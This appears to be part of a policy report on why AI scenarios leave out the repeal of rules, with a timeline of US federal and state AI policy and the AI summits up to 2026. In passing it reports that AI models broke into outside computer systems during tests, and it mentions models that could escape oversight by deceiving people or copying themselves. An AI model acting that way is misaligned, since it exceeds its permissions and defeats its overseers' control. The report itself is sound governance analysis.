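An author may have left repeal out of a scenario because they thought it impossible, or only because the format had no place for it. Authors seldom explain what they left out, so readers have to infer the reason from how they worked. The reason matters because not every omission is a mistake.

### Causes in the method

The simplest explanation is that many stories describe a target year and skip the changes leading up to it. This fits the sets by GO-Science and the Millennium Project, but it can't be the whole explanation. The two dated storylines, by Kokotajlo and dw2, have no clear repeal either, and GO-Science's 2023 stories list 15 turning points, none of which is a policy change.

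The 2026 update offers a better defence, because in it GO-Science tells readers that the real future could move from one scenario into another. An official could therefore create a reversal by starting in Augmented Growth, where allies share safety standards, and moving to Take-Off, where safety has lost priority. But an official who tests a plan against one scenario at a time won't think to do this.

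Placing scenarios on an axis can also hide reversals. A scenario at the weak end of a governance axis includes a rollback only if the rules were stricter at the start, so readers need to know where on the axis the world began.

In its 2026 guidance on scores, GO-Science asks readers to interpret them relative to the present, and explains that even a 1 for capability means systems much more capable than today's. That is sensible for technology, because people rarely forget how to build it. On a governance axis, the same convention would make today's rules the minimum, so no score could represent repeal. GO-Science's cooperation axis avoids this problem because its low end includes fragmentation and conflict.

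Leaving out reversal is reasonable for a plan that starts in 2030, because the planner needs to know only the level of regulation that year. If no government requires safety reports then, a plan that needs them will fail, whether or not the requirement ever existed. But a plan that starts in 2025 and uses the reports for three years has to account for reversal, because the planner must decide what to do with the staff and contracts when the reports stop coming.

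A third possible cause is that teams check scenarios for coherence and discard those that seem contradictory. They might reject a future in which the public worries about AI while governments loosen the rules, although voters can elect a deregulating government for reasons unrelated to AI. Coherence checks can't have removed reversal from GO-Science's 2023 exercise, which had no axis for strictness and so no reversal to reject. The checks are worth keeping, because a set of scenarios full of contradictions would be useless, but teams could publish the scenarios they discard.

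### Causes in what authors wanted to write

Some authors wanted to recommend rules. dw2 entered a contest that required a bright future, and in his story the world adopts principles he had developed himself, so it would be odd to expect him to repeal them. But an author who wants a rule has a practical reason to ask what happens if the next government cancels it, since the author may then decide to ask for a law instead of a decree. The wish to recommend rules also doesn't explain why explorative scenario sets left reversal out, because they aren't meant to recommend anything.

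Planners may also think elections are too political to write about. A government office would understandably hesitate to publish a story in which an ally's opposition party wins and scraps the country's AI rules. But this is mostly guesswork, and the 2026 update is evidence that GO-Science was willing to mention elections. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, and hostile states use AI agents to talk to voters before elections. GO-Science treated elections as something AI affects, though, not as something that changes AI policy.

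Other authors were more willing to include election results. Kokotajlo named the winner of a US election three years in advance, and Intelligence Rising uses dice to choose the president's party. Rolling dice is a good way to address the worry about politics, because nobody has to predict a winner or appear to want one.

The remaining explanation is that authors extended the trend they could see, which in AI was a run of new principles, laws and institutes. Psychology may be part of the reason. Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach (2023), in *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, cite experiments in which people deciding how to change something looked for things to add and overlooked things they could remove, even when removing would have worked better. Scenario writers might do the same when inventing a government's next move, but the experiments tested how people make their own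 decisions, not how they predict other people's.

The 2026 update is a rough test of whether the trend explains why authors left out repeal. If they did so only because they had never seen an AI rule repealed, later scenarios should include one. GO-Science noted the change in US policy in its introduction, but it used the same method as in 2023 and again included no clear repeal. So for this set, the method probably matters more than the trend. The test isn't conclusive, because the most obvious American rule to repeal was already gone.

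### The case for expecting more rules

Extending the trend would be reasonable if governments hardly ever remove rules, and a body of research supports that premise. In *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (2019), Adam, Hurka and colleagues argue that developed democracies produce policies faster than they end them in nearly every field, which they call policy accumulation. Even liberalisation can add rules. For example, a country that legalises prostitution starts to regulate it like other service industries.

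Their data cover environmental, social and "morality" policy in 21 OECD countries from the 1970s onwards. For each field, the researchers draw a grid with policy targets, such as carbon dioxide from industrial plants, on one side and instruments, such as taxes and emission limits, on the other. Each combination that a country uses counts as one policy, so a single law can add many policies, or none if it only restates old rules. Hinterleitner and colleagues report that Italy's environmental policies filled 5 per cent of the grid in 1976 and 37 per cent in 2018.

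Two later studies give averages across countries:

- **Environment:** *Testing theories of policy growth* (2024) covers 21 OECD countries from 1976 to 2020. The average country went from 40 policies to 115. In 2020 Japan had the fewest, with 46, and France had the most, with 230.
- **Social policy:** Fernández‐I‐Marín, Knill and Steinebach (2023), in *Do parties matter for policy accumulation?*, counted policies on pensions, unemployment and children in 22 OECD countries from 1976 to 2005. The average country started with about 10.3 and gained about six more, a rise of 60 per cent.

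The increase is clear, but its exact size is uncertain. Hinterleitner and colleagues put the growth in environmental policy at fivefold, compared with less than threefold in the 2024 study for the same 21 countries and years.

There are good reasons to leave reversal out. People who benefit from a policy come to expect it, and interest groups organise around it, so politicians lose support if they end it. Adding another policy is usually easier than replacing a bad one. CORDIS's *Unlimited Growth?*, the European Commission's summary of a follow-on project, says that governments dismantle or terminate existing policies "only very rarely".

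The finding on political parties seems to give the scenario authors an even better reason to leave reversal out. Fernández‐I‐Marín and colleagues found that left-wing and right-wing governments were about equally likely to add social policies, and concluded that a change of government was unlikely to slow the growth in these policies. If AI regulation worked the same way, a writer could have ignored elections without losing much accuracy.

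### Growth in the total and the loss of a rule

Policy accumulation means that governments add more policies than they remove. The monotonic assumption is much stronger, because a single removal makes it false. In the social policy figures, the 22 countries added about 180 policies, but a net gain of six each comes to only about 135. If both figures use the same count, governments must have ended roughly 45 policies, or one for every four they added. Gravey and Jordan also found many cuts in EU environmental law, even though expansion was more common.

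The grid also leaves out strictness. Fernández‐I‐Marín and colleagues give the example of a payment to mothers for giving birth. Introducing the payment counts as a new policy, but changing its size doesn't count, so a government could cut it by 90 per cent without changing the total.

The total number of policies can rise while protection gets weaker. Right-wing governments were 1.87 times as likely as left-wing ones to introduce waiting periods before people could claim benefits, and each waiting period counted as an extra policy. In AI, a government could start a grant scheme for developers and halve the number of companies that have to report safety tests. The count would go up by one even though regulation was being reversed.

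Hinterleitner and colleagues acknowledge that most research on policy growth concentrates on additions and implicitly assumes that governments rarely abolish existing policies. This doesn't undermine the figures from the grid studies, which can record removals, but it is a reason not to treat the whole literature as independent confirmation that removals are rare.

### Whether AI rules resemble environmental law

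Environmental policy is a useful comparison for AI policy. It was a young field in the 1970s, so the data cover it almost from the start, and it grew quickly. An author who expected AI policy to grow the same way had a precedent.

The precedent applies best to Europe. In the 2024 study, EU membership raised the chance of a new environmental policy by about 170 per cent. A system in which national associations of employers, unions and others negotiate policy with ministers raised it by about 80 per cent. The United States has neither. A writer could reasonably have used these figures to predict that the EU would keep adding AI law, but they were a weaker guide to US policy.

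A rule's legal form also affects how easily it can be reversed. The researchers collected their policies from legislation, regulations and decrees, many of which had years to build up supporters. An executive order on AI has few beneficiaries in its first year, while the companies that bear its costs are already aware of them. Thrower (2017) wrote in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* that later administrations can easily change a president's orders. A president only has to issue a new one, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

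Presidents regularly revoke their predecessors' orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Some policies go back and forth for decades. Ronald Reagan barred US aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, and since then Democratic presidents have lifted the ban and Republicans have restored it.

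Leaving reversal out of the scenarios looks more reasonable when all executive orders are counted. Presidents issued nearly 6,500 between 1937 and January 2021, and about three-quarters were never revoked. The average chance of revocation in the next presidential term was 11 per cent, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party. Orders that moved or gave away government property lasted longer than orders that only set rules, because a president can cancel a reporting duty more easily than get back land that the government has sold.

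The number of executive orders in force also kept rising after the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a mass revocation in 1986, even though individual orders were being revoked throughout. So a writer could correctly predict that there would be more orders in force in ten years and still be wrong to assume that a particular one would survive.

Voluntary pledges fit the comparison worst. Governments like informal commitments because they are flexible, but that also makes them easy to abandon. A company or government can drop a pledge without repealing anything, so a count based on legislation wouldn't include the loss.

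Authors therefore had good reason to expect more AI rules in total, but not to leave reversal out of every story in an explorative set. Something with an 11 per cent chance clearly can happen, and one story could have included a repeal without anyone thinking repeal likely.

### What authors could have known before November 2024

The general weakness of executive orders was public knowledge before any of these sets existed, but the threat to Biden's order came much later and became clearer in stages.

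| Date | Public signal | Scenario work at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Thrower publishes her study of how long executive orders last | None of the coded sets exists yet |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the AI order | The Millennium Project, Kokotajlo and dw2 finished long ago; GO-Science published its five stories that month |
| Soon afterwards | Trump signals at campaign events that he would get rid of it | GO-Science is still working on its full report |
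| December 2023 | Trump promises at a rally in Iowa to cancel it on his first day | GO-Science's full report is dated the following month |
| 8 July 2024 | The Republican platform promises repeal | Intelligence Rising is near the end of the 43 games its organisers reviewed |

Two news reports carried early signals. Fortune (2024) compared the candidates' records on AI that July, and The Washington Times quoted Trump's specific pledge in the Iowa speech: "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order."

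In its platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. A hurried reader could have missed the pledge, because none of the twenty headline promises that open the document mentions AI, and the pledge comes later, in a chapter on the economy, just after a passage on cryptocurrency. But the trade press noticed it straight away. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* reported the pledge and described the platform as a policy roadmap in case Trump won.

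At least one specialist thought the Republican pledge to repeal the Biden order was predictable. In R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a critic of the order, called the pledge an "unsurprising backlash" and objected to the White House making AI law "by executive decree". He was arguing about how the government should make rules, but using an executive order also made the policy easy to remove.

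None of this counts against the Millennium Project in 2019, Kokotajlo in 2021 or dw2 in 2022. Biden had not yet issued his AI order, so nobody was threatening to revoke it, and AI wasn't yet much of a party issue. Even in July 2024, Fortune suggested that this could be the first presidential election in which the candidates offered competing visions for AI. Trump had also signed AI orders in 2019 and 2020, and Biden left them in force, so the one change of party in the White House these authors could have studied would have reassured them.

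It is fair to criticize the earlier authors for leaving out the general possibility of reversal. They could have known that presidents revoke each other's orders, and that after a change of president the US had said it would leave the Paris climate agreement. Without inside knowledge or a prediction about a particular election, they could have written a story in which a future government adopts an AI rule and its successor scraps it, although they would have had to invent the rule first.

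GO-Science's omission is harder to judge. Its five stories came too early to include the order's repeal. The full report is dated about a month after the Iowa rally, which was perhaps too late to rewrite a story but still left time to add a repeal to the exercise on shocks. A short note on publication in April 2025 could also have warned officials that the order had been repealed.

Leaving out reversal is harder to justify in works from the second half of the election campaign. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which has not been coded for this report, came out in June 2024, six months after the Iowa pledge and a month before the platform. If it also leaves out reversal, that will be stronger evidence of an oversight than the same omission in any of the older stories.

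## What US federal AI policy did from 2023 to 2026

The US federal government changed direction on AI twice between 2023 and 2026. President Biden required the developers of the largest models to report to the government, and President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. From June 2026, Trump's administration brought back some oversight of new models, mostly by agreement with the companies. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI in these years, but California and New York each passed one, so state policy took a different direction from federal policy.

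| Date | Event | Government | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order makes developers of the largest models report to the government | Federal | Tightening |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Federal | Rollback |
| May 2025 | Trump signs a law against intimate deepfakes | Federal | Tightening |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops a licensing rule for chip exports | Federal | Rollback |
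| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Federal | Disputed: drift or rollback |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws, 99 to 1 | Federal | Standing still |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Federal | Standing still |
| September 2025 | California adopts SB 53 | State | Tightening |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Federal | Standing still |
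| December 2025 | New York adopts the RAISE Act | State | Tightening, from 2027 |
| June 2026 | Trump's order creates a voluntary review of new models | Federal | Re-tightening |
| June 2026 | The administration puts export controls on an Anthropic model | Federal | Re-tightening |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a safety accord with Trump | Federal | Disputed: re-tightening or standing still |
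| December 2026 | Three frontier AI bills are before Congress | Federal | Standing still |

A storyline that followed this path would count as reversing for the federal government, however a coder settled the disputed rows.

### What Biden's order required

Most of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), consisted of instructions to federal agencies. One section led to duties for companies. It told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from anyone developing, or planning to develop, a very capable general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Developers had to report:

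- any training under way or planned, and how they were protecting it from theft and sabotage
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they were guarding them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department worked out a better definition, the reporting requirement for models applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, probably more than any developer had used by then. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

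The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was using the act to collect reports by the end of January 2024. That September, the department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

Biden's order did not let the government stop a release. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, described it as already light-touch because it relied heavily on voluntary commitments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's later order called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The sources disagree about whether the duty was a burden, but the code stays the same because removing even a light duty is a rollback.

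### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The reporting duty ended with it because no regulation had been finalized to continue it. This is the clearest rollback in the record because the duty was binding and in force, and nothing replaced it for more than a year.

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and called for an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). Revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. The new order therefore directed officials to review all actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

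Some of the rules for the government's own use of AI survived this review. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its 2024 instructions to agencies. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI and test systems that could seriously affect people. But the new version dropped some protections, such as letting people opt out of certain AI decisions and deal with a human instead. Under the rule taken from Gravey and Jordan, these cuts still count as a rollback even though other requirements remained, but a smaller one.

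The AI Safety Institute also survived, under a new name. The Commerce Department set it up after Biden's order, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still test models by agreement, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would also oppose foreign regulation that the US considered burdensome.

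The change at CAISI resembles the invented case of Norland's institute, whose staff had moved on to winning export orders. It is better classified as drift, because CAISI's staff kept testing models and the institute had never been able to compel companies to take part. A coder could still call it a rollback, because Lutnick presented the change as freeing innovators from the old standards. The US had already refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025.

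The federal government also loosened controls on chip exports. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required companies to get licences to export advanced AI chips to much of the world. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule would have applied, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping it. Nobody had yet had to comply, but the department set no new date, so this is a rollback for the same reason that an open-ended postponement is. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China.

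Federal AI regulation became stricter in one area during the same months. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. Almost every member of Congress voted for it. Describing all US AI policy in 2025 as moving in one direction would therefore leave out a binding new law, although this law has little to do with the most capable models.

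### An action plan and a failed moratorium

The White House published the action plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations. According to the White House, it called for agencies to find and remove "onerous regulations" that held back AI. It also proposed that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan only proposed repealing rules, so it counts as no change in regulation. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order against ideological bias in the AI models that the government buys, which added a condition for companies seeking federal contracts.

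In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican leaders in the Senate changed the ban into a condition for states to receive federal money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The vote was a defeat for deregulation, but a failed proposal counts as no change in policy. The state laws it would have made unenforceable stayed in force.

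### The order against state laws

Trump tried again on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order contains two main complaints about state laws: that fifty different sets of rules are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups, and that some states make companies build ideology into their models. Its example of the second is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which, according to the order, may force models to give false results.

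The executive order relied on pressure because a president can't repeal state laws by executive order. It created a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also called on officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

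These instructions bind only federal agencies, and companies must still obey state law. The order therefore counts as standing still, though a planner in 2025 would have been right to worry about it. If a court strikes down a state law because of a federal lawsuit, or a state weakens a law to keep its funding, the coder should record a rollback for that state on the date of the change.

### California and New York move the other way

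Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation.

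SB 53, which partly overlaps with the federal duty, came into force on 1 January 2026, less than a year after that duty ended. Biden's order required companies to give the federal government information privately, including test results and training plans. Much of the information SB 53 requires is public, so officials in Britain, for instance, could read it without asking Washington. But a company's published account of its own precautions is less useful to them than its raw test results.

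New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after Trump had issued his order against state AI laws. Lawmakers had agreed to changes that brought the bill closer to California's. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Its duties apply from 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 they are not yet in force.

Other states were less consistent. In August 2025, Colorado postponed the start of a law from February to June 2026, and Trump later criticised that law in his order. This counts as a delay because the state set a new date. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislatures have mostly focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions about people. Two large states had regulated frontier AI by the end of 2026, so a storyline in which "the states" regulate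 it would be too broad.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The federal government changed direction again after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. The government's alarm began with Mythos, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but Fortune (2026) reports that he cancelled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a voluntary version without a ceremony on 2 June.

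Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models. It works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for how good a model is at cyber operations, and decide what level makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, makes the decision.
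3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is for them to use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The executive order places the 30 days for government access before a model's release to trusted partners, and it sets no fixed gap between that release and a public launch. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and other reports mistakenly place the 30 days before public release.

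PPC Land, a trade news site, reads the order as a revival of the review that Trump had abolished, and thinks its structure closely mirrors Biden's requirement. The two have less in common than this suggests:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
| What the government gets | Reports, including test results | Access to the model |
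| Can a developer refuse? | No | Yes |
| Can the government block a release? | No | No |

Trump's order is weaker in the way that matters most to a planner, because taking part is voluntary for developers. It is also narrower, since it does not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking. But it lets the government test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's results. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

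The order counts as re-tightening because that term covers new oversight as well as new rules. It did not restore what Trump had revoked, and Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained that it still let companies release powerful models. Another law firm, Skadden, thought the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

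### How voluntary the review is

The June order formally imposes duties only on government bodies, not on developers. Those bodies had to improve their own cyber defences, set up a clearing house for software vulnerabilities and design the review. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Within two weeks, however, the administration used another of its powers. It put binding export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, because it feared that foreign adversaries would use the model against American companies and infrastructure. SiliconANGLE also reports that the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, without mentioning any legal power behind the instruction.

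A company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review would have known about both cases. This may be why some observers think the system is voluntary in name only. One Senate bill would require approval before release, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, by late 2026 the US had a stricter regime in practice than any Biden introduced, even though the order behind it expressly does not create such a regime.

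The review is best coded as voluntary re-tightening, and the controls on Fable as binding re-tightening that applied to one company's model. People disagree about whether developers now need the government's permission in practice. Two interventions are enough to make a company cautious, but they don't amount to a rule that other companies could look up or the next administration could repeal.

The details of the review were also slow to appear. The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August, the companies were about to see a draft, but the White House had not yet published how they would submit models or what the tests would involve.

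### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump took two actions on AI on 29 September 2026, and neither created a legal duty for companies. One was an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which required federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but did not change the rules on AI.

The other was an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

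- controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the others and make sure that the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and that Trump still opposed legislation. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, the vice-president took the same position that day and praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

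In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. In December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates, which the accord had lacked. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives them:

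| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The commitments now have dates but are still voluntary. They include no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company keeps its promise if it hires an auditor by the end of December.

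Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks took it to mean that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu (2026) reports both views in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and reads the accord as making self-regulation the official American response, but notes that it leaves room for later "laws or regulations".

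Re-tightening is a slightly better code for the accord than standing still, though a weak one. The board committees, internal checks and deadlines go further than the promises four of the six companies made to Biden's White House in July 2023, and a commitment counts as governance even if nobody can enforce it. Standing still would also be a reasonable code, because no legal duty changed and the 2023 promises were similar, including testing by outside experts before release.

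### The bills in Congress

Congress was under pressure to act in 2026 but had passed nothing on frontier AI by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill that same week. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

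By 4 December, there were three serious proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, leads the current version.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
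- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm when their models do something unintended. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of this would take 18 months to start.

The FRONTIER Act's effect on state laws changed when the bill was revised. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version in July. It would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and could have tightened federal rules while overriding stricter ones in California. None of the three proposals in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable shift in what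 was politically acceptable. Obernolte had not put his name to the revised version.

All three bills count as no change until one becomes law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then expires, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control.

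## What the AI summits did from Bletchley to New Delhi

While US policy changed direction, the international AI summits shifted their focus away from risk. Governments mentioned risk 18 times in their first joint text, in 2023, and not at all in their latest, in 2026. But no government seems to have withdrawn from an earlier declaration, so their agenda mainly drifted rather than reversed, though one promise made at the Seoul summit is harder to classify.

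All four summits produced voluntary texts, so each scores 1 on the 0 to 4 scale, and the scale can't register the change.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Stated aim | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | AI in the public interest and narrower digital divides | Sharing AI's benefits |
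| Signatories of the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| Company pledges | Tests before release | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds | A coalition on AI's environmental impact | Data on jobs, and tests in more languages |
| Follow-up | Slow access for testers | Pledges still stand, but the Paris text has no risk thresholds | The UN has set up the dialogue and scientific panel that signatories backed | Next summit planned for Geneva in 2027 |

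### From frontier risks to shared benefits

The British hosts of the first summit wanted to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to identify the risks they shared and to build policies in each country to address them, but did not promise any particular rule.

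Four leading developers also agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Follow-up was therefore incomplete even when the agenda was entirely about safety.

In Seoul, safety became one of three goals. Leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the dangers in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024). It covers models that could help people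 make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. China did not sign either text.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies made the most specific pledges of the series. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, reproduces them in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, a company that could not do so would not develop or deploy the model at all. However, the companies set their own thresholds, with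 advice from governments "as appropriate".

The Paris summit had six priorities, including access to AI, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. In the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), safety appears in only one of them, in a list of seven adjectives. The main company initiative was about energy and the climate. Its 91 partners included 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

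The US and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government thought the text did too little about national security and was too vague about global governance. A coder should therefore not treat the two refusals as shared support for looser rules. Refusing to sign also left both countries' earlier commitments in place, and both are still listed as Bletchley signatories.

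Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China. It had the support of 88 countries and organisations when the text came out, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92. The declaration has seven themes, or "chakras", including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. It may have attracted so many signatories partly because it requires little of them. Most of its sections end with governments taking note of a voluntary platform, charter or set of principles.

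In New Delhi, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam signed a separate set of commitments. They agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI at work and to extend their testing to more languages, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The consultancy notes that the second pledge includes safety testing, but that safety was not a core theme of the summit.

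### Counting safety and the economy

A word count gives a rough measure of the change. The figures below cover the main text from each summit, including section headings but excluding the title and list of signatories. "Safety" includes "safe" but not "safeguards", and "risk" includes "risk-based". The economic column counts every word beginning with "econom", except in the name of the OECD.

| Text | Safety | Risk | Economy | Voluntary |
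|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 15 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul, leaders | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The decline was less steady than it looks in the table. The Seoul leaders' text mentions safety more often for its length than Bletchley's, which is almost twice as long. Seoul's low count for risk is also misleading, because the ministers' statement, which isn't in the table, uses the word 22 times. The bigger change came in Paris, where two of the statement's four uses of the word "safety" itself are in a sentence praising the earlier summits.

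The change is a little smaller than the zeros for New Delhi suggest. In a section of the declaration called "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Some of what used to be called safety may now come under security, as at Britain's renamed institute. But the section does not mention weapons, misuse or people losing control of AI, all of which were in the texts from Bletchley or Seoul.

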